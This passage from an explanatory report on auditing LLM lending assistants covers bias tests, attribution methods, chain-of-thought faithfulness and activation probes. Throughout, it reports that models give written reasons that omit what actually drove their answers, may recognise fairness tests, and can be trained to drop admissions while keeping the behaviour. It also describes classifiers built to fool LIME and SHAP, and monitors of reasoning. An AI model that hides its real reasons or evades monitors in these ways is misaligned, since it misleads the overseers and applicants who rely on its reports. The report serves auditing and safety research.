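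The researchers then replaced the stated race with less direct signals. In another experiment, they kept the stated race but told the model to "use no bias".

| Version of the test | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| Name that most people associate with one race | 1.3 points | 10 basis points |
| City with the highest or lowest share of Black residents in the state | None detected | 6 basis points |
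| Race stated, with the instruction to use no bias | None detected | 14 basis points |

The instruction was easy to add and helped a lot, but a bank that checked only approvals would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. A different instruction, to comply with fair-lending laws, removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap. GPT-4 Turbo's written answers revealed none of this. When the researchers asked whether it would discriminate, its answer was that it relied on objective criteria.

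All eight models in the study, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, recommended higher rates for Black applicants, though not all showed a gap in approvals. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants, compared with nearly all of those about white applicants. A tester who discards prompts without a usable answer could miss this difference.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a talk on the same research, compares the recommendations with the outcomes of 1,000 real loans. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates for Black and white borrowers differed by about 5 basis points after adjustment for credit quality, a gap that could be due to chance. When the prompt included race, the gap was 43 basis points. The two groups fell behind on payments at similar rates, so the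 repayment records don't justify charging one group more.

### What newer models do

The eight models were the most advanced available in April 2024, so these figures are not a reliable description of current models. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found the same pattern in slightly later models. When a simple prompt stated race, two Llama 3.1 models and one Mistral model produced interest-rate gaps of at least 13.1 basis points, the gap an earlier study had found before adjusting for other differences between borrowers.

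Two studies from 2026, unlike earlier ones, did not detect bias in the models' answers. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction. When the models rated loan applications one at a time, the data ruled out a gap as large as the one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid requests. When the models ranked several loan applicants side by side, the test was too imprecise to rule out a gap that large. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, found no difference in approvals across 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications.

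*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared fourteen models on pairs of job applications and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between generations. Only one model favoured white-sounding names. Testing only for harm to the group that lenders have historically disadvantaged would miss such a reversal, even though US credit law forbids discrimination in either direction.

These results are encouraging, but the 2026 lending tests signalled race only through names, and even in 2024 names produced much smaller gaps than stated race did. The tests also used short prompts written for research. A bank whose assistant reads bank statements and personal letters still has to run its own test.

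### Comparing the full range of answers

A yes-or-no comparison misses some of an assistant's behavior. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), of the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, propose running each prompt many times and recording how often each answer appears. They then change the prompt and compare the two sets of frequencies.

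Suppose the assistant can decline an application, approve it or refer it to a specialist. Given one applicant's original letter, it declines 70% of the time, approves 10% and refers 20%. Given the corrected letter, the frequencies are 55%, 20% and 25%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, (15 + 10 + 5) / 2 = 15 points, which is the share of answers that moved from one category to another. It is zero if the two sets of frequencies are the same and 100% if they have no answer in common.

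For risk managers, the most useful addition is a measure of how well a control works. If *P*₀ is the probability of an unwanted answer without the control and *P*₁ the probability with it, the control's effectiveness is 1 − *P*₁/*P*₀. Garcia-Lorite and Merino demonstrate this on a question about the best music album ever. One of Google's smaller models named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs. The figure fell to zero when the prompt said that the user disliked the album, and to 74% when it only called the album overrated, so the controls were 100% and 18% effective, respectively. A bank could evaluate an instruction to ignore spelling in the same way. If it can put a cost on each wrong answer, it can also report the expected loss with and without the control.

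The frequencies also give the bank a baseline for monitoring. After the supplier updates the model, the bank can run the same prompts again and measure how much the answers have changed.

In their other experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino described to the model a borrower whose debt payments were 40% of her income, along with rules that clearly put her in the medium-risk category. With some wordings of the question, the model answered "high risk" in some of the 100 runs, and asking it to review the ratio didn't reliably help. With one wording, the model sometimes began with "high risk" and then corrected itself. Every answer to that wording was right if the tester counted the final classification, but software that read only the first line would have passed on the wrong classification in those cases. The bank's file therefore has to state how the bank turns a written answer into a result.

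The method is sound, but 50 runs are too few for some of the paper's comparisons. Garcia-Lorite and Merino describe an answer's probability as changed if it moves by more than six percentage points. If an answer's true probability stays at 90%, two samples of 50 will differ by more than that about one time in four. Two samples from the same prompt will also usually be some distance apart, so the measured distances also need to be compared with a baseline from rerunning the same prompt. The researchers point out that rare answers may never appear in the sample and that the cost grows with every variation.

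### Dividing a recommendation among its inputs

Matched pairs test one factor at a time. Feature attribution methods try to estimate how much each of the inputs contributed to a single output. The best known are Shapley values and LIME.

The Shapley method gave exact shares for the scorecard. For a model with *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

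The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The term *v*(*S*) is the output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The first bracket is the weight that comes from averaging over every possible order, as with the scorecard.

For example, suppose an applicant has a clumsy letter and two missed payments. The bank compares these with a corrected letter and no missed payments, running the model many times on each of the four combinations.

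| Letter | Missed payments | Runs that end in "decline" |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | None | 10% |
| Clumsy | None | 40% |
| Corrected | Two | 30% |
| Clumsy | Two | 90% |

With two features, both weights are one half. The letter's share is ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 45 points, and the missed payments' share is ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 40) = 35 points. The shares add up to the full rise from 10% to 90%. But unlike the table, they don't show that either problem alone would probably not have led to a refusal. If the bank has run all the combinations anyway, it should file the results.

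LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one input. For a text, it deletes words at random to create hundreds of variations, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula that predicts the output from which words remain. Variations closer to the original count for more in the fit. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation.

Individual words are poor units for this kind of test. Deleting "no" from "no missed payments" reverses the meaning, so the method may attribute a large effect to a word that means nothing on its own. If the same fact appears in both the letter and the application form, deleting it from only one may not change the answer, even though the assistant relies on that fact. The result also depends on whether the tester deletes words, sentences or whole documents.

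Deleting words also produces text that no applicant would write. This is a particular problem for the lending assistant, because random deletions worsen a letter's English, and the quality of the English is the factor in question. Swapping whole facts can create contradictions, such as a form that shows 80% credit utilisation next to a letter about having just paid off every card. The assistant's answer to such an application may be poor evidence of how it answers real ones.

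The explanations are also unstable. Two runs of LIME on the same application can rank the words differently because each draws different random variations, and the model's own randomness adds to this. In the example above, the letter's share is 10 points larger than the missed payments' share. If the bank had run each combination only 20 times, the margin of error on that difference would be about 29 points, too large to tell which reason should come first in a refusal letter. The bank would need about 170 runs of each of the two middle combinations to be reasonably sure.

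Someone can also exploit the artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminated against real people but gave harmless answers to the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. In one experiment, the classifier used only race to predict reoffending for real people, but switched to an irrelevant feature when a record looked artificial. LIME then usually named the irrelevant feature as the most important. The technique also worked against SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, but less well.

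Researchers have since found partial remedies. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, generated more realistic records, which are harder for a deceptive classifier to tell apart from real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a way to detect such classifiers and limit the damage to the explanation. These defences address deception in tables of data but do not solve the problem of choosing meaningful features in a letter.

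A bank can avoid most of these difficulties by treating the letter, the payment record and the income statement each as a single feature and replacing each with a realistic alternative. With only three features, it can test every combination, which makes the method an extended matched-pair test. LIME is still useful for finding a suspicious phrase for a tester to examine more carefully.

### What the answers cannot reveal

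A behavioural test covers only the inputs that the testers tried. In Tripathy and Buckmann's study, the model that had treated matched mortgage applicants equally became biased against those with Black-associated names after another language model repeatedly adjusted the prompt. The prompt never included an instruction to be biased. If a bank rewrites its assistant's instructions after a test, the test doesn't show how the assistant will behave under the new ones.

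The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Slack's classifiers were designed to do. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models earlier requests and asked what each had been for. When a request had contained the same application under four names, the models described it, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers had disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, the figure was 2%. Giving the models a list of possible purposes produced misleading answers, because they then picked "fairness test" for about 70% of the disguised requests, whether or not these contained a racial contrast.

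It is less clear that recognition changed the decisions. In the obvious tests, the models ranked all the candidates equally, but they also did so when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties. Even so, a bank should not rely on a test that the model can easily identify. It can send the two versions of an application as separate requests, so that the model never receives them together, and make small edits to real applications instead of inventing new ones. If clumsy letters lead to more refusals in daily use than the test predicted for similar applicants, the bank should also investigate.

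Finally, a matched pair can show that an input matters without showing why. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases that Vohra and Ravikiran used, warns that names signal social class as well as race, so a gap between the results for two names could reflect either. The clumsy letter poses the same problem, but the tester can narrow down the explanation by adding a sentence that says where the applicant was born. If the errors count just as much when the letter says she was born nearby, it is less likely that the model was inferring her birthplace from them. It is still possible, because the model might give the added sentence little weight and still associate the errors with foreigners.

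## Using the model's written reasoning as evidence

Before the lending assistant recommends declining an applicant, it may write several hundred words about her payments, her income and her letter. The bank can file this chain of thought as an account of the decision only if the text reports the facts that produced the recommendation, and researchers have developed several tests of whether it does. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match three of these tests to the problems they can detect:

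| Possible problem | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled on an answer early and then wrote a justification for it | Plant a hint in the prompt | The hint changes the answer, but the text doesn't mention it |
| The model needed the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that computation | Cut or corrupt the text | The answer stays the same |
| The exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see | Paraphrase the text | The answer changes |

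### Planting a hint

The hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the cues changed the models' answers but were not mentioned in their reasoning. Young repeated a later version of the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The hints included a reference to a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, and an answer key obtained without authorisation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. In those cases, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

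Suppose 200 answers switch to the hinted option and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases. The faithfulness score is 50/200 = 25%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 31%.

Some of the 200 answers would have switched to the hinted option without the hint, because a model's answers vary from run to run. On a question with four options, a model that changes its first answer can move to the hinted option or to either of the other two. Suppose 40 answers moved to the other two, 20 to each. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any of these three options, about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were also due to chance. That leaves about 180 switches attributable to the hint, and the score rises to 50/180 = 28%.

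This correction is too small if the hint points to the right answer, because a model that tries again is more likely to reach the right answer than a random one. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the non-profit evaluator METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, without any hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the 200 switches came from 400 questions that the model had first got wrong, then at this rate it would get about 123 of them right without any hint. That would leave only 77 switches due to the hint, and the score could be as high as 65%. Testers should rerun the original questions several times instead of relying on the simple correction.

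The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which found, by Young's account, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models Young tested averaged 69.7% over 10,276 influenced answers, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful, and two models of the same size (32 billion weights) scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

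DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests the increase may be due to more explicit hints, changes to the hosted model, and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone can change the result a lot. When Young used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, the average score rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

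The two methods' results differed most for the professor's opinion. The keyword method counted 97.3% of the influenced answers as faithful and the judge only 53.9%, apparently because many texts mentioned the professor without presenting his opinion as a reason for the answer. A lending assistant could similarly misrepresent the role of a branch manager's note by mentioning the manager's doubts but justifying the refusal entirely by the payment record. A bank that tests for this has to decide beforehand whether a mention alone counts as faithful.

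By the judge's count, models were least faithful about the hint that they had given the same answer before (35.5%) and most faithful about the unauthorised answer key (79.4%). This is a problem for lenders, because an application file may well contain an earlier recommendation or a senior colleague's opinion but will rarely contain anything like an unauthorised answer key.

In a rougher keyword count, Young also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that keeps only the rationale printed with the recommendation is therefore likely to miss influences that appear in the reasoning text, though some suppliers withhold that text.

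The score leaves out every case in which the hint did not change the answer. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. These omissions matter less to a lender, which has to tell an applicant only the factors that counted against her. The study also scores how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor, based on its faithfulness and how much it spells out. When the cue was the professor's opinion, QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 81.7%, and the ordinary Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%.

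### Altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered models' written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. Young reports that the answers of Claude models depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes.

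To run the cutting test on the lending assistant, the tester saves the written reasoning behind a recommendation, deletes the second half, returns the rest to the assistant and asks for an immediate recommendation. She repeats this with less and less text until none is left. If the assistant repeats its original recommendation for 97 of 100 applications with the full text and for 91 with none, the writing made a net difference in only about six cases. For the other applications, the assistant could have reached its recommendation without it.

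For the corruption test, she changes "two missed payments" to "no missed payments" in the reasoning and leaves the application alone. If the recommendation changes, it depended on that sentence. If it stays the same, the assistant may not have used the reasoning, or it may have detected the contradiction and relied on the application, which is what the bank would want. The tester has to let the assistant continue writing to see which is more likely. She may also learn very little from an error in the last paragraph. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which corrupting a step had no effect beyond 70–85% of the way through the text.

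In the paraphrase test, another model rewrites the reasoning without changing its meaning. If inserting the paraphrase changes more recommendations than reinserting the original text, the exact wording affected the recommendations in a way that a reader can't see, and the bank can't treat the text as a complete account.

These tests show whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is true. Text that the model didn't need may still be accurate, just as a loan officer who recognises a hopeless application at a glance can still explain correctly what is wrong with it. The reverse error, trusting text because the answer depends on it, is more dangerous. Clumsy English in a letter might lead the assistant to write about the applicant's missed payments more harshly than usual, and the harsh paragraph might then lead to a refusal. If the tester deletes that paragraph, the recommendation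 changes, so the text passes the test even though it never mentions the letter.

### Comparing the stated factors with the effective ones

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, address that gap by comparing what a model's explanations mention with what changes its answers. They use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or a job candidate's age, and to write versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times.

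The researchers then calculate two numbers for each concept. The causal effect measures how far the answers shift when the concept changes. If *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *P*′(*y*) its probability after the change, the effect is

Σ *P*′(*y*) × ln[*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)],

averaged over the changes they tried. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If the assistant declines an applicant 70% of the time with her original letter and 40% with the corrected one, the effect is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.19. The other number is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question, so it is 1 if mentions rise exactly in line with effects, about zero if they are unrelated, and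 negative if the explanations favour the concepts that matter least.

In an invented example, the assistant's explanations for one application look like this:

| Factor | Causal effect | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| English in the letter | 0.19 | 0% |
| Missed payments | 0.12 | 90% |
| Credit utilisation | 0.02 | 80% |
| Years at address | 0.00 | 10% |

The correlation is −0.20. It would have been 0.70 if the explanations had mentioned the letter 90% of the time, even though they would still have exaggerated the role of utilisation. A reviewer learns much more from the table than from the score, because the table shows that the explanations leave out the most influential factor.

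Matton and colleagues tested three models from 2024 or earlier on 30 questions that invite social stereotypes and 30 from medical exams. On the stereotype questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The ranking is uncertain because the samples were small and the margins of error wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the stereotype questions). The scores can also be misleading. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the stereotype questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the effect of safety training that makes a model avoid choosing between people.

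The individual cases are more worrying than the averages. Asked to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, GPT-3.5 picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still picked the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. In one medical question, Claude's answer depended most on the patient's mental state on arrival. Its explanations never mentioned this but always mentioned her vital signs, which affected the answer less than a quarter as much.

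This test is the most useful one for a lender because it measures what a refusal letter has to get right. The bank can reuse the matched applications from its behavioural tests, so it only has to count what the explanations mention. It should check the second model's work, because Matton and colleagues found that theirs sometimes made mistakes. Their method can also fail when two concepts are closely related, such as missed payments and a low credit score, because the assistant can infer one from the other.

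### Contradictions without a planted cue

Planted hints are artificial, and models might describe their reasoning accurately when nobody is trying to mislead them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this with ordinary factual questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X, and used similar pairs for dates and locations. A model that answers "no" to both must be wrong once, and its reasoning may show how it justified the contradiction.

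Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that one.

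Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the error matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria. They acknowledge that a question's wording may instead affect which facts the model recalls, so the reasoning might faithfully reflect the use of different facts.

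A bank could adapt the test by asking its assistant which of two applicants is the safer borrower, then asking again with their order reversed. However, a low rate of contradictions would not show that the written reasoning is faithful. An assistant that always marks applicants down for clumsy letters, without mentioning the letters, would answer consistently in both orders. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise call consistent behaviour necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the internal computation.

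### What the two sides disagree about

Researchers draw different conclusions from such results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning can mislead and is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. METR and OpenAI consider written reasoning one of the best available sources of evidence about a model.

METR suspected that the usual hints were too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything, so it doesn't have to mention the hint. METR therefore wrote 131 clues, some of which required calculation, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve on their own. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of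 working it out. This test is more lenient than the usual one, because a model could pass without acknowledging that it had used a clue.

METR also gave a second model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those without. It did about as well when the clue was trivial and the reasoning omitted it, perhaps because the reasoning didn't contain a real solution to the problem. METR acknowledges that the conditions were favourable. The prompts pushed the models to use the clues, and the problems in the runs without clues were easier, which may have helped the second model tell the two groups apart.

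OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using 13 evaluations, some of which concern bias or flattery. In almost every setting, a monitor that read a model's reasoning predicted its behaviour much better than one that saw only its actions and final answers. Longer reasoning usually made prediction easier. However, in one test of whether a model was trying to please the user, even the reasoning revealed little.

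The two sides are partly answering different questions. Barez and colleagues ask whether the text explains how the model reached its answer. METR and OpenAI ask whether the text lets a reader notice particular kinds of behaviour. A text that doesn't explain the answer can still alert a reader to a problem. For example, if the assistant's reasoning often focuses on where applicants were born, the bank should investigate, even if other texts don't mention it.

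For credit decisions, METR's own view of where the method works supports the sceptics. METR expects written reasoning to reveal complex behaviour, such as planning sabotage, but warns that it may not reveal simple behaviour, such as taking protected characteristics into account when reviewing a CV. Reacting to clumsy English or a foreign name is just as simple. The evidence that written reasoning reveals what influenced a decision is therefore weakest for the influences that a fair-lending reviewer most wants to find.

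Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text which fails the hint test by omitting a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short narrative leaves out most of a model's computation. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. This is a fair criticism of the test as a general measure of faithfulness, but it doesn't help a lender much, because a refusal letter must not omit a principal reason.

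A detector as good as METR's would also raise mostly false alarms if improper influences were rare. If 1% of 10,000 recommendations depended on an improper influence, the detector would catch about 99 of those 100 cases and wrongly flag about 376 of the other 9,900. Only about one flag in five would be correct. A bank could use the detector to choose which applications to rerun, but not to decide which applicants had been treated unfairly.

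Asking the model directly is less reliable. OpenAI tried asking follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way. The questions helped a monitor mainly because it could read the new reasoning the model wrote before replying. They helped less when the monitor saw only the replies.

### Why the evidence can decay

Test results for reasoning text can go out of date because the text is a by-product of training, and developers keep changing how they train. The clearest danger is rewarding the reasoning for looking good. Davies and Bearman warn that if a developer penalises a model whenever it writes that it relied on something improper, training may remove the statement without ending the reliance. OpenAI describes its models' reasoning as a private space where training does not penalise what they write.

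A bank could itself make its assistant's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If it fine-tunes the assistant on loan officers' ratings, and the officers reward reasoning that sounds like the credit policy, the assistant will learn to write that way even when something else drives its recommendations. The bank should have the officers rate only the recommendations and keep the reasoning text out of the training signal.

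The effect of rewarding only correct answers is less clear. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without affecting accuracy. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models which learned to exploit hints during training mentioned them less than 2% of the time. However, OpenAI followed two of its large training runs and saw no material loss of monitorability, though it cautions that longer runs might have a different effect. These studies measured different things on different models, so a bank can't assume that a supplier's next training run will be harmless or harmful.

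Larger models may also need to write out less of their reasoning, because they perform more computation for each token. OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The small model costs more to run, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax", but a bank that cares about the reasoning text might choose to pay it.

In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) used more than 30,000 questions to measure how much models can do without written reasoning. They express the result as the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. For leading models, this time has doubled roughly every year for six years, and it exceeded three minutes for GPT-5.5. Their median forecast is more than seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A loan officer forms an impression of a covering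 letter in well under three minutes, so a current model may well be able to do the same without writing anything about it. If the forecast is right, models could do much of the work on a simple application this way by 2030.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to Davies and Bearman. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its reasoning was still legible. Legibility is worth measuring separately, because reviewers can't use reasoning they don't understand. Davies and Bearman suggest scoring it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model whose ratings people have first checked against their own.

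### What a file may say about the text

How much a bank can claim about the assistant's reasoning depends on which tests it has run on its own applications.

| Statement in the file | Evidence that must accompany it |
|---|---|
| "The assistant wrote this text before its recommendation." | The stored text, with the model version, prompt and settings |
| "The recommendation depends on the text." | Results of cutting and corrupting the text, next to the rate of change when the tester puts the original text back |
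| "The text names the main factors behind the recommendation." | For each factor, its measured effect and how often the text mentions it, plus the results of planted hints |
| "Reviewers use the text to find suspicious cases." | The share of known cases that they caught and the share of harmless ones that they flagged |

A bank can't get most of this evidence from its supplier. Davies and Bearman reviewed the disclosures of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI has published data and code for part of its own evaluations, which a bank's technical staff could adapt, but a result on science questions is weak evidence about loan applications.

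Each result should state the date, model version and rerun baseline, as in any behavioural test, and also the number of cases in which the tested factor changed the recommendation. If a language model judged the texts, the file should include the instructions given to that model and show how often people agreed with its judgments on a sample. The results of Young's two scoring methods differed by 13 percentage points on the same answers, so a faithfulness rate means very little without a description of the judge.

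Even an assistant with excellent results will sometimes leave the deciding factor out of its written reasoning, so the bank still has to check each refusal. It can treat the factors mentioned in the reasoning as possible causes and rerun the application without each one. It can also test unmentioned factors that have mattered in other cases, such as the quality of the English.

An honest entry for the lending assistant might read: "The assistant writes reasoning before each recommendation, and we store it. In our March test, correcting the English in the covering letter changed 40 of 1,000 recommendations, compared with 5 when we reran the applications unchanged. The reasoning mentioned the applicant's English in 6 of the 40 cases. We do not treat the written reasoning as the reasons for a decision, and we will repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model."

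## Reading what the model represents internally

If the lending assistant's written reasoning never mentions an applicant's English, the bank can still look for its influence in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the application. The bank can record activations only if it runs the model itself, so a bank that rents its model has to rely on the supplier's measurements. A single letter can produce millions of these numbers, with no labels to show what they represent.

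### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its assistant infers from a covering letter that the applicant was born abroad. It takes 2,000 letters from applicants whose birthplace it knows, half of them born abroad, and runs each letter through the model. It then saves the activations at the last token in one of the middle layers, perhaps 4,000 numbers per letter, and fits the formula

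log-odds of foreign birth = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₀₀*h*₄₀₀₀,

where each *h* is an activation and each *w* is a weight that the bank estimates. The formula has the same form as the scorecard.

Because the probe has more weights than there are training letters, it can fit those letters perfectly by chance, so only its results on other letters count. Testers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random letter with the property than to a random letter without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The bank should also test the probe on letters of a different kind, such as those from another region. If the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the probe probably learned something specific to the training letters, such as the names of a few employers.

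A reviewer should ask how well a simple classifier does when given only the words in the letters. If that classifier also reaches an AUC of 0.95, the probe shows little more than that the letters themselves reveal where their writers were born. Even if the probe's AUC is low, the model may still contain the information in another layer or in a form that a linear formula can't detect.

Even an excellent probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They gave the model a passage in Spanish, found the pattern in its activations that stood for the word "Spanish", and replaced it with the pattern for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead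 of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was about equally easy to read in all these tasks, but changing it affected only some of the answers.

With a probe alone, the bank can therefore write that the activations contain information about the applicant's birthplace, but not that the assistant takes her birthplace into account. To support the stronger claim, the bank has to change the activations and see whether the recommendations change.

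### The hiring study

Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for race and gender in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They studied hiring, but their work is the closest match to what a fair-lending reviewer would want to know about a loan decision.

Researchers took 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed only the candidate's name and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the four open-weight models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most two percentage points.

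The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gap persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

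A bank that tests its assistant with a short prompt may miss a gap that appears when the prompt includes the bank's name, values and lending policy.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers examined the 63 résumés for which the decision had changed with the candidate's identity, and again found no acknowledgement that race or gender played a part. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams, citing transferable skills from government work, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, citing in part his mostly government and military experience. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, as answers do when testers rerun a prompt, and in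 those cases there was no influence of race or gender to report.

To reduce the gaps, the researchers edited the activations of the open-weight models. They first ran the models on a separate set of artificial descriptions of people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* in the space of activations. They also calculated the midpoint *m* between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation vector *v* with

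*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*) *u*,

which moves it to the midpoint along *u* and leaves everything else alone. If the two groups average 2 and 4 along the direction, for example, a résumé at 4.5 moves to 3. The researchers made this edit for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

The remaining gaps were mostly below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but listed membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. Because the researchers had found the race direction without using colleges, this suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. A college also signals prestige and region, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

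The table shows the edit's side effects for the prompts with realistic details. The knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

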